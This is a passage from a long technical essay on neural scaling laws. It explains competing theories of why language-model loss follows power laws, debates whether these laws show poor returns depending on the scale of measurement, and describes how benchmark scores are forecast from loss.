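| 100 | 12.7% | 1 in 1,960 | 196,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1 in 49,200 | 4.9 million |

Each row has about 60% less excess loss than the one above and requires ten times the parameters and 25 times the data. The data requirement grows faster because the additional skills are rarer as well as more numerous. The exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data.

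In this theory, a model learns each skill abruptly, but the loss declines smoothly because the n-th skill removes only a fraction a/n of the excess. If a is 0.4, the tenth skill removes 4% and the thousandth removes 0.04%. Michaud and his co-authors tested this by giving small networks strings of bits from 500 artificial puzzles. The answer to each puzzle depended on whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or an even number of ones. The frequencies of the puzzles followed the power law with a = 0.4. On any one puzzle, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly once the network or the dataset was large enough. The average loss over all the puzzles followed the predicted power laws, though the results were noisier for parameters than for data.

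If the theory is right, a forecaster could predict when an ability will appear by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. Measuring such frequencies in a real language model gave much less conclusive results. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models trained on about 300 billion tokens. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training, on the assumption that they relied on the same skill. One group consisted of continuations of numbered sequences. Pythia's loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the group sizes should have followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, since the uncertainty is more than twice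 the 0.083 under test. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted Pythia's losses with a floor, the loss exponent nearly doubled, which would raise the expected value for group sizes to about 1.16. Most individual tokens also improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud's team suggests that these tokens draw on many skills at once, but calls discreteness probably its riskiest assumption.

Under this theory, a scaling law's data exponent, a/(a+1), must also be smaller than its parameter exponent, a. Hoffmann's constants satisfy this, but Besiroglu's corrected constants do not. Their parameter exponent is 0.35, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02. Kaplan's data exponent is also larger than the parameter exponent.

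Outside language, there is better evidence that models learn common skills first than that they learn each skill all at once. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The frequencies of positions in its games followed a Zipf-like distribution, largely because of the way games branch. In Connect Four, its networks evaluated the most frequent positions best, even though these came early in the game and were the hardest to solve by search. When Neumann and Gros varied the randomness of the program's moves, the Zipf exponent and the scaling exponent changed together, but their relationship wasn't linear, whereas the quantization model predicts that it should be. The error also rose smoothly from common positions to rare ones, with no sharp boundary between learned and unlearned positions.

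Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, keep the discrete skills but let some of them build on others. The network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, given the skills it already has. If the k-th skill uses parameters in proportion to k^s, the parameter exponent drops from a to a/(1 + s). Values of 0.58 for a and 0.66 for s would reproduce both of Besiroglu's exponents, but this isn't evidence for the theory, because two adjustable numbers can match almost any two exponents. Minniti and his co-authors tested their formulas only on bit puzzles with s = 0.

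### A limit that follows from word counts

Skills are hard to identify, let alone count. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, starts instead from the frequencies of words and proves a chain of theorems that leads from there to scaling laws. Each step needs its own assumptions:

1. **From Zipf to Heaps.** Heaps' law states that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. If the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to k^(−1/h), with h between 0 and 1, the first t words contain about t^h different ones, and the chance that the next word is new falls as t^−(1−h). The proof requires words to be independent, or at least not too dependent. Real words come in bursts, which weakens the result.
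2. **From Heaps to Hilberg.** According to Hilberg's hypothesis, the entropy of a text with t words is a part proportional to t plus a part that grows as t^h. This follows if each new word brings some minimum of information that nothing earlier could have revealed. Dębowski's model is a source in which every token names a fact and states whether it is true. The answer is unpredictable the first time and never changes afterward.
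3. **From Hilberg to scaling.** A model can't know facts that it has never met, so after training on D tokens, its excess loss is at least proportional to D^−(1−h). Nor can a model with N parameters store an unlimited number of facts, which gives a second minimum proportional to N^(−(1−h)/h).

With a = 1/h − 1, these are the same two exponents as in the quantization model. Here, however, they limit how fast the loss can fall, and a real model's loss may well fall more slowly.

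Earlier researchers estimated h at about 0.8 by compressing collections of a billion or so words in many languages. The limits are then 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters. Kaplan's exponents are well within these limits, but Besiroglu's, at 0.37 and 0.35, exceed them. Taken literally, Besiroglu's exponents mean that DeepMind's models improved faster than any model could. The assumptions may fail for real text, 0.8 may be wrong for web pages, or the Chinchilla law may put the floor too high, which would make the exponents too large. Combining the two limits with C ≈ 6ND gives a maximum exponent for compute of 0.11. Besiroglu's is 0.178, whereas the Meta team's fits with an extra exponent, which had lower floors, gave 0.10 and 0.07.

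### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from two properties of text that they can measure. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they found to be roughly n^−β. (This β describes the text and is not the Chinchilla law's β.) Statistics gathered from D tokens contain random noise of about 1/√D, so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which n^−β sinks to that level. This usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). The second property is the value of a longer context: the lowest possible loss with n tokens of context approaches its final value as n^−γ. Substituting the usable distance for n gives an excess loss proportional to

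D^(−γ/(2β))

The formula contains nothing that Cagnetta and his co-authors could adjust to fit the scaling curve. They applied it to TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Excess loss removed by ten times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 35% |
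| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 28% |

On TinyStories, for example, ten times the text lets a model use tokens 3.7 times further back.

They then trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. The exponents they fitted to the losses matched the predictions, within the margins of error, for all eight dataset sizes on WikiText and the first ten of twelve on TinyStories. The formula should fail once the usable distance approaches the longest context the model accepts. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths have the same shape apart from a change of scale. After rescaling, the measured curves did coincide, and no other theory has passed such a precise test on real text.

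The test has limits. Cagnetta's team couldn't measure the entropy of long contexts by counting, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, though several kinds of model gave the same value. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within the usable distance, which held for contexts of up to 12 tokens, the longest they checked. Their rescaling treats the irreducible loss as negligible, so the predicted exponents are more comparable to Kaplan's than to Chinchilla's. The usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, the correlations weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the scaling exponent should change once the usable distance passes that point, so a match at small scale doesn't guarantee the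 same slope at large scale.

### Power laws from data that have none

The quantization model, Dębowski's theorems and Cagnetta's formula all derive the power law in the loss from a power law in the text. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the power law in the loss from geometry instead. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. These points may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

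Suppose that the surface has d dimensions and that a model with N parameters divides it into about N patches. The width of each patch is then proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model makes a linear approximation within each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the width. Cross-entropy grows with the square of small errors, so the excess loss is proportional to the fourth power of the width, or

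N^(−4/d)

Halving the width always cuts the excess loss to a sixteenth, but it takes 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the number of dimensions. That means 16 times as many with four dimensions, which gives an exponent of 1, and about a trillion times as many with 40 dimensions, which gives an exponent of 0.1. A high dimension would therefore explain both why the exponents are small and why they hold over many orders of magnitude.

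Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to data. The model learns about the surface near each training example, and the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). Parameters and data should therefore have similar exponents, and in their simplified linear model they are equal. This fits Besiroglu's 0.35 and 0.37 better than the quantization model does. Bahri and colleagues also found that merging the categories in an image-recognition task left the exponents unchanged, while using different images or adding noise to them changed the exponents strongly, as expected if the exponent depends on the shape of the input data.

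The formula works well when researchers control the dimension. Sharma and Kaplan generated data with small random networks that had between 2 and 19 input features, trained other networks to imitate them, and found exponents close to 4/d. The formula fits language less well. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside a GPT-type model, for which the formula gives an exponent of at most 0.044. They treat 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, because text may have a simpler structure that a model can use, so a higher exponent doesn't refute their theory. But an exponent of 0.35, fitted with a floor, would imply only 11 dimensions, which is much further from the measured value. Barkeshli and colleagues object more generally that text consists of separate tokens with no obvious surface. This objection is less decisive, because the theory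 concerns a surface that the network constructs internally.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) concludes that loss can fall as a power of model size, for a wide range of data, because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. The reason may be geometric. Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If interference adds to the loss in proportion to this overlap, doubling the network's width halves the loss it adds. The number of parameters grows as m² if depth is fixed and as m³ if depth grows with width, which would give exponents of 1/2 or 1/3 respectively, and 1/3 is close to Chinchilla's exponent.

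Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain a power law for the loss to follow one. They drew a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections and generated sequences by walking from node to node, choosing among each node's connections with equal probability. They then trained small transformers to predict the next node. Nothing in the sequences followed a power law. No node was much more common than the rest, and correlations decayed exponentially. The excess loss still fell as a power of parameters and of data, with average exponents of 1.03 and 0.75 respectively. Exponential curves fitted the losses much worse than power laws did, with squared errors about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

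So power-law data are unnecessary for a power law in the loss. The counting baseline had already shown this for the data exponent. The random graphs don't settle whether such data are also unnecessary for exponents as small and stable as those of language, because they are poor models of that behavior. Their exponents rose sharply with the size of the graph, from about 0.7 for both inputs with 1,000 nodes to 2.4 for parameters and 1.4 for data with 50,000. Real text gave values between 0.35 and 0.55 in all four of the team's setups. A finite graph also eventually runs out of rarer things to learn. A graph whose connections followed a power law gave nearly the same exponents as the random one, 0.82 and 0.74, so a power law in the data doesn't guarantee small exponents.

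A second set of experiments approached real text in stages. The simplest sequences reproduced only the frequencies of pairs of adjacent tokens in web text. The next ones came from small transformers trained on that text. The same two-layer design learned all of them:

| Training sequences | Estimated floor (nats per token) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pairs only | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
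| Output of a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Theories based on frequency alone have trouble explaining the first row. Those sequences kept the Zipf-like word frequencies of real text, yet the parameter exponent was close to 1. It fell by half only when the sequences gained structure beyond neighboring tokens. The result isn't conclusive, because the team had removed the rarest pairs to keep the experiment manageable, and the rarest items matter most in the quantization model. But it suggests that the small data exponent and the small parameter exponent may have different causes, in which case two of these theories could each correctly explain one exponent.

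### Whether better algorithms could change the exponent

An improved algorithm may multiply effective compute by a constant, or it may raise the exponent, in which case its advantage grows with scale. Raising Besiroglu's exponent for compute from 0.178 to 0.20 would be equivalent to having 1.3 times the compute after one tenfold increase, 4 times after five, and 17 times after ten. Small experiments could easily miss such a change, even though it would matter a great deal to a long-range forecast.

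In most of the theories, the text determines the exponent. In the quantization model, a more efficient network fits each skill into fewer parameters or learns it from fewer examples, which changes only the constant. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, the network's design affects the exponent mainly through the dimension of the surface the network constructs. They cite the finding by Kaplan's team that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, had similar exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues think a broad class of deep networks may share one exponent and differ only in their constants.

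A better exponent may still be possible. In Dębowski's terms, γ equals 1 − h, the upper limit for data. Cagnetta's formula divides γ by 2β, which is about 1.8, so transformers would achieve only a little more than half of the possible exponent. Cagnetta's team point out that convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, outperformed transformers on an artificial language with a hierarchical structure. They also cite earlier work that beat power-law scaling by selecting the training data carefully.

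The exponent may also depend on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several optimizers in a simplified model with two skills. Under ordinary gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rarer skill was inversely proportional to its frequency, as the quantization model assumes for training in a single pass. An optimizer that used only the sign of each adjustment learned the rarer skill after the same delay however rare it was. Adam, a widely used optimizer, fell between the two. If each additional skill took the same number of steps, the exponent for training time would rise from a/(a+1) to a, or from 0.29 to 0.40 in the example above. However, the effect was clear only for the first few skills and when frequencies fell steeply. Also, no optimizer can learn a skill that is missing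 from the training text.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a perfect training procedure for each model size might, in principle, remove the power law in parameters altogether, because small models often have room for a solution that training fails to find. On real text, their two-layer transformers had exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.51 for data with standard settings. With maximal update parameterization, which adjusts initial values and learning rates to the width of the network, the parameter exponent rose by about 40%, to 0.50, but the data exponent fell to 0.41. The context length and batch size also differed, so the parameterization may not be the only cause. Combining each pair of exponents with the formula for r gives a compute exponent of 0.21 with standard settings and 0.22 with maximal update parameterization.

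## Whether the returns are poor depends on the scale of measurement

An exponent as small as 0.05 means that compute has to grow enormously to lower the loss a little. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord therefore argued that the scaling laws, which persuaded AI companies to spend so heavily, are actually evidence of very poor returns. His arithmetic is right, but whether the returns are poor depends on how one measures output, and his measure is one of many that rank the models in the same order.

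### Compute as the twentieth power of accuracy

When OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, it published a chart showing the model's score on hard high-school mathematics problems rising steadily with compute. Ord points out that the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in the score took several times as much compute as the one before. Computer scientists usually take the need for exponentially more compute to make linear gains as a sign that a problem is intractable, or at least that the method is close to brute force.

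He finds a similar weakness in the scaling laws of Kaplan's team. On their chart for compute, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold. Because a measure on which lower is better is awkward to think about, Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, a = 1/L. The loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), so accuracy is proportional to C^0.05, and solving for compute gives

C = k × a^20

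where k is a constant. By the same reasoning, the data needed grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if its cost grows as a fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that those powers are rarely above 3. He doubts that anyone would call a problem with a 20th power tractable. In his view the Chinchilla results are even worse, because their curve bends away from a power law, and better algorithms help only by making k smaller.

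Ord doesn't conclude that the companies were wrong to scale up. He said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that most academics would have ruled out a method that needed a bigger experiment than any computer science department had ever run, while the pioneers of scaling saw that a company could afford it. The benefits might also rise much faster than accuracy. A system that could replace more than half of human labor would justify enormous spending, and earlier systems might earn enough to pay for their successors. Ord judges progress to be impressive relative to time but not relative to resources. He also allowed in the interview that the loss might be a bad measure, and said that capabilities as people experience them had scaled quite well.

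### Halving a logarithm

Loss may be a bad measure for this purpose because it is already a logarithm, so halving it is different from halving the number of mistakes on an exam. The same millionfold increase in compute that cuts the loss by a factor of 2, from 6 to 3, cuts the perplexity by a factor of 20, from 403 to 20. If Ord had defined accuracy as the reciprocal of perplexity, compute would have grown as roughly the 4.6th power of accuracy over this range.

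An equal step in loss always multiplies the probability of a text by the same factor. Suppose that a better model lowers the loss by 0.10 nats per token. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens rises by a factor of e^0.1, or about 10%. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a passage of 1,000 tokens the factor is

(e^0.1)^1000 = e^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³

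A steady linear fall in the loss is thus an exponential rise in the likelihood of the text.

The factor of 10⁴³ depends on the passage length, which is arbitrary, so it doesn't mean that the better model is 10⁴³ times better. With 10 tokens, the same improvement gives a factor of 2.7. Both probabilities are also too small to matter by themselves. If the loss started at 2.0 nats, the probability of the passage rose from about 10^−869 to 10^−825, and neither model would ever produce it by chance.

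Two real models show how far apart the verdicts can be. Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's test code, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The irreducible loss of that code is unknown, so the table assumes 0.60 for illustration:

| Scale | GPT-4 | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats per token) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 16% lower |
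| Reciprocal of loss (Ord's accuracy) | 1.10 | 1.32 | 20% higher |
| Perplexity | 2.48 | 2.14 | 14% lower |
| Reducible loss, with a floor of 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% lower |
| Likelihood of a 1,000-token passage | e^−910 | e^−760 | 10⁶⁵ times higher |

With a floor of 0.50, the reducible loss would have fallen by 37% instead of 48%. None of these percentages tells a reader that one of the models could do research mathematics. (Some of that difference comes from post-training, which doesn't affect these losses.)

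### One curve that slows, runs straight or speeds up

Any increasing transformation of a score keeps the models in the same order. It can also change the shape of the curve completely. The next table takes the losses that Besiroglu's constants give for the best division of compute, with E for the floor of 1.817, and expresses them on four scales:

| Compute (FLOP) | L | 1/L | −ln(L − E) | 1/(L − E) |
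|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 0.392 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 0.434 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.467 | 1.13 | 3.1 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.492 | 1.54 | 4.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.510 | 1.95 | 7.0 |

Each row has ten times the compute of the row above. The loss and its reciprocal both improve by less with each row. The negative logarithm of the reducible loss rises by 0.41 every time. The reciprocal of the reducible loss grows by about half at every step, so its gains keep getting larger. The same five training runs therefore show diminishing returns, steady progress or acceleration, depending on the measure.

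On Ord's scale, where accuracy is 1/L, the loss floor E keeps accuracy from ever exceeding 0.55, only 40% above that of the model in the first row. Replacing 1/L with 1/(L − E) removes this limit, and compute then grows as the 5.6th power of accuracy instead of the 20th, which is still steep.

The comparison with intractable problems also depends on the scale. In complexity theory, the resources needed to solve a problem are a function of its size, such as the number of cities on a delivery route, which the analyst can't redefine. Accuracy has no such fixed unit. Under Kaplan's law, the compute needed to reach accuracy a is polynomial in a if a is defined as 1/L, but exponential, proportional to e^(20a), if a is defined as −ln L. Both definitions rank models in the same order, but computer scientists class polynomial growth as tractable and exponential growth as intractable.

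A smooth change of scale can bend a curve gradually, but it can't create or hide a sudden change in slope. Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. On any smooth scale, the slope equals the slope of the loss multiplied by a factor that depends only on the loss at that moment. This factor is the same just before and just after the break, so it cancels when the two slopes are compared, and the speed-up at that point is about sevenfold whether the chart shows loss, perplexity or Ord's accuracy.

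### The search for a natural unit

We can't choose between these scales by mathematics alone, so the reason for preferring one has to come from outside the metric. Barnett and Besiroglu, quoted in *What I Read* (2023), make the same point about forecasting. They argue that scaling laws can predict the loss, but that predicting when AI will reach some level of performance also requires a way to interpret the loss.

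The reciprocal of the reducible loss does have one such interpretation. It is proportional to the number of tokens of human text that an ideal judge, who knows both the true probabilities and the model's, needs on average to tell that the model didn't write the text. Each token gives the judge, on average, L − E nats of evidence. Odds of 100 to 1 take ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so the judge needs about 6 tokens for the model in the first row of the table and about 32 for the one in the last. Doubling the reciprocal means the judge needs twice as many tokens, but whether that makes the model twice as useful is still an open question.

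This problem is worse for benchmark scores. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* objects to drawing conclusions from the slopes and turning points in charts of the percentage of tasks solved. If a benchmark's designers happened to include many tasks of similar difficulty, a small improvement in ability can produce a large jump in the score. Vaintrob is more comfortable with quantities that already mean something, such as the profits an AI agent earns or how much faster people work with AI help.

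In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that even these would measure capability itself. Claims about speed or acceleration need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis compares prediction loss to human reaction time. Psychologists can measure reaction time exactly, and it is somewhat related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as smart. Equating capability with an exponential measure also leads to strange conclusions. If the measure doubles every six months, every seven-month period brings a greater advance than all of previous history.

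Combining many benchmarks doesn't supply a natural unit either. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organization Epoch AI estimates from many tests, relies on an assumed curve to convert test scores into capability. Lewis cites Epoch's own comparison of two options, in which an S-shaped curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the data and a clipped straight line explained 86.8%. The two fit almost equally well, but the choice between them affects the distances between models.

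Measures can also disagree about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several metrics sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but a straight line best fitted the results on WeirdML V2. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests the reason may be that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. Lewis suspects that the apparent acceleration on the other metrics comes partly from the tests, because newer benchmarks concentrate on reasoning and separate similar models more sharply, though he considers the evidence for this far from conclusive.

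Some scales are still better than others. Lewis grants that people can roughly compare large differences, and that capability is surely closer to linear in Epoch's index than in the index raised to the 250th power. He also takes some hope from the history of the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, and scientists developed a proper temperature scale only by improving the instruments and the theory together over a long period. For now, he considers economic measures the least bad. The price a customer will pay for a better model measures what the improvement is worth, though it may not measure how much more capable the model is.

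### Money as the scale

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a similar idea to defend the spending in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, but that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential." He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

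Value can grow exponentially with intelligence and still bring diminishing returns on compute. If intelligence is ln C, where C is spending on compute, and value grows as e^(b × intelligence), then value is proportional to C^b. When b is below 1, each additional dollar of compute brings in less than the one before. When b equals 1, value grows in proportion to spending, and returns increase only when b is above 1. Super-exponential growth would mean that b itself kept rising, but Altman gives no measurements to support this.

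Ord gave 80,000 Hours an example of how the spending could run out. If ten times the compute brings in only five times the revenue, b is about 0.7. After three such steps, a company uses 1,000 times the compute for 125 times the revenue, and investors may stop paying for the next step.

OpenAI's own figures look better than that. Friar (2026), its chief financial officer, reported in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company's compute capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. That is 9.5 times the compute and 10 times the revenue, or a b of about 1.02. Ben West, who had worked on measuring how long a task AI can complete, raised these figures in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). Ord accepted them but thought it more likely that revenue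 determined how much compute OpenAI could afford than the reverse. He doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have produced ten times the revenue.

A simpler reason not to treat 1.02 as a scaling exponent is that the figures aren't limited to training. A company with ten times as many customers needs more chips to serve them even if its models never improve. Revenue also isn't profit, and in January SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's annual loss would more than double to $17 billion.

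Returns can also be measured in labor. In the same thread, West sketched a simple argument that because people earn a constant hourly wage, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much, which can't make up for compute costs that more than double. He thought this too crude to be right. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reported that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August. That figure measures effort, though, and an agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a person's.

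OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) recommends measuring the cost of a finished task, including retries, supervision and errors, which avoids this difficulty. This measure is sensible for a customer, but it doesn't isolate the return on training. The same article reports that better management of context and earlier reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a public set of puzzle-like tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens and without any change to the model.

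### The limit on exponential inputs

The compute needed to get from one model to the next doesn't depend on the scale used to measure performance. By Ord's figures, training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, or about 70 times as much at each step. Two more such steps would bring training compute to about 10²⁹ FLOP. Ord cites Epoch AI's figure of fourfold annual growth in compute. At that rate, each step takes about three years, and compute grows about a millionfold in ten years. Chips, electricity and money are finite, so this growth can't continue indefinitely, however well the models perform.

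Changing the scale of measurement can't weaken this part of Ord's case, which he put at the center of his position in the 2026 discussion. He expected the contribution of additional processors to AI progress to fall by about half, even if the scaling laws for pretraining continued to hold, with appreciable slowing from 2027 onward. He also allowed that new methods might take over as old ones ran out, as has happened repeatedly in computer chips. In February 2026 he said that scaling was running out of steam for pretraining, and OpenAI's loss began to fall faster that same month. The faster fall doesn't refute him if it came from better algorithms, since his claim was about adding hardware.

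Better algorithms also ease the limit on spending. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the practical burden of diminishing returns depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent of the loss. If efficiency triples every year, as in the estimate Ord uses, the compute needed for a given loss falls by two thirds a year, and spending can grow more slowly than effective compute. How soon spending reaches its limit then depends on b. If b stays well below 1, investors will probably stop paying before the companies run short of chips, power or text. If b is 1 or more, the companies can keep paying until one of those runs short.

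## From loss to benchmark scores

Forecasters usually translate loss into benchmark scores, because a customer or a regulator can't tell from a lower loss what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and the usual score is accuracy, the share that a model gets right. Accuracy generally rises as loss falls, but along an S-shaped curve, so the gain in accuracy from a given drop in loss depends on where the model already is on that curve.

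### Why accuracy follows an S-shaped curve

On a test with four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, and no model can score more than 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how gradual improvement can look abrupt between these limits. Suppose a model's skill grows in proportion to the logarithm of its scale, but the benchmark records only whether that skill exceeds each question's pass mark. If a few questions are very easy, a few are very hard and most are in between, the score of a steadily improving model rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

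Researchers usually describe this with a sigmoid, the standard S-shaped function. For a four-option test, it is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss on the correct answers, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is. Here are the results for an invented test with L₀ = 1.00 and k = 13.86:

| Loss (nats per token) | Accuracy | Gain from the row above (points) |
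|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 25.6% | |
| 1.25 | 27.3% | 1.7 |
| 1.15 | 33.3% | 6.1 |
| 1.05 | 50.0% | 16.7 |
| 0.95 | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 0.85 | 91.7% | 16.7 |
| 0.75 | 97.7% | 6.1 |

The first reduction of 0.1 nats raises the score by about 2 points and the fourth raises it by 25, although the model's predictions improved by the same amount both times. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 32% at a loss of 0.95, but the actual score is 75%. A line through 50% and 75% would reach 125% two rows later. When the score is plotted against the logarithm of compute, the upper half of the curve is also more stretched out than the lower half, because each further reduction of 0.1 nats takes more compute than the last.

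Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. Near the midpoint, the score on this test rises 2.6 points for every 0.01 nats the loss falls. A 2% error in the predicted loss, about as large as the Chinchilla law's average error on the biggest Farseer runs, would change the predicted score by 5 points.

### Two fits in a row

Developers often forecast benchmark scores in two stages. They first use small models to fit a scaling law for the loss on the benchmark's correct answers. Unlike pretraining loss, this loss covers only the tokens of the answer, given the question. They then fit a sigmoid that converts the loss into accuracy.

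*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta's researchers trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP each, and kept the best size at each level of compute. They fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of compute to the loss on the correct answers in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. To fit the sigmoid, they added the older Llama 2 models, some of which were trained with much more compute. The forecast for the final model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was slightly too low.

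That is impressive for an extrapolation of 3,800 times beyond the largest small run. But Meta showed this for only one benchmark and already knew from the Llama 2 models how accuracy behaves at lower losses, so only the first stage had to extrapolate all the way from small models to the largest.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the method more broadly, on eight benchmarks. They trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, and used them to predict the scores of two larger models. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the other had 13 billion and was trained with 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. These runs used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. For the first stage, the team fitted the Chinchilla equation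 separately to each benchmark. For the second, they used about 1,400 measurements taken during and after the training of the small models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Error for the 7B model (points) | Error for the 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
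| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points. On the two ARC tests, the first stage overestimated the loss, so the predicted accuracy was too low. Noise explains some of the differences between benchmarks. The second stage tended to be least accurate on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated most near the end of training. The same small models later predicted scores on three of the steadier benchmarks to within 3 points for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

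The fitted sigmoids also differed greatly in steepness. At the steepest point of each curve, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on HellaSwag for every 0.01 bits per byte that loss fell, but by only 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA. No single rate converts loss to accuracy, even among multiple-choice tests of common sense.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the loss on correct answers with the loss on ordinary web text. The average error fell to between 2 and 4 points, but the errors grew on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks with the most questions. They recommend the loss on correct answers as the safer general choice, because web text may have little in common with a new test.

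### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A model on the flat left end of the S-curve can improve for a long time with no visible effect on its score. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases of this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

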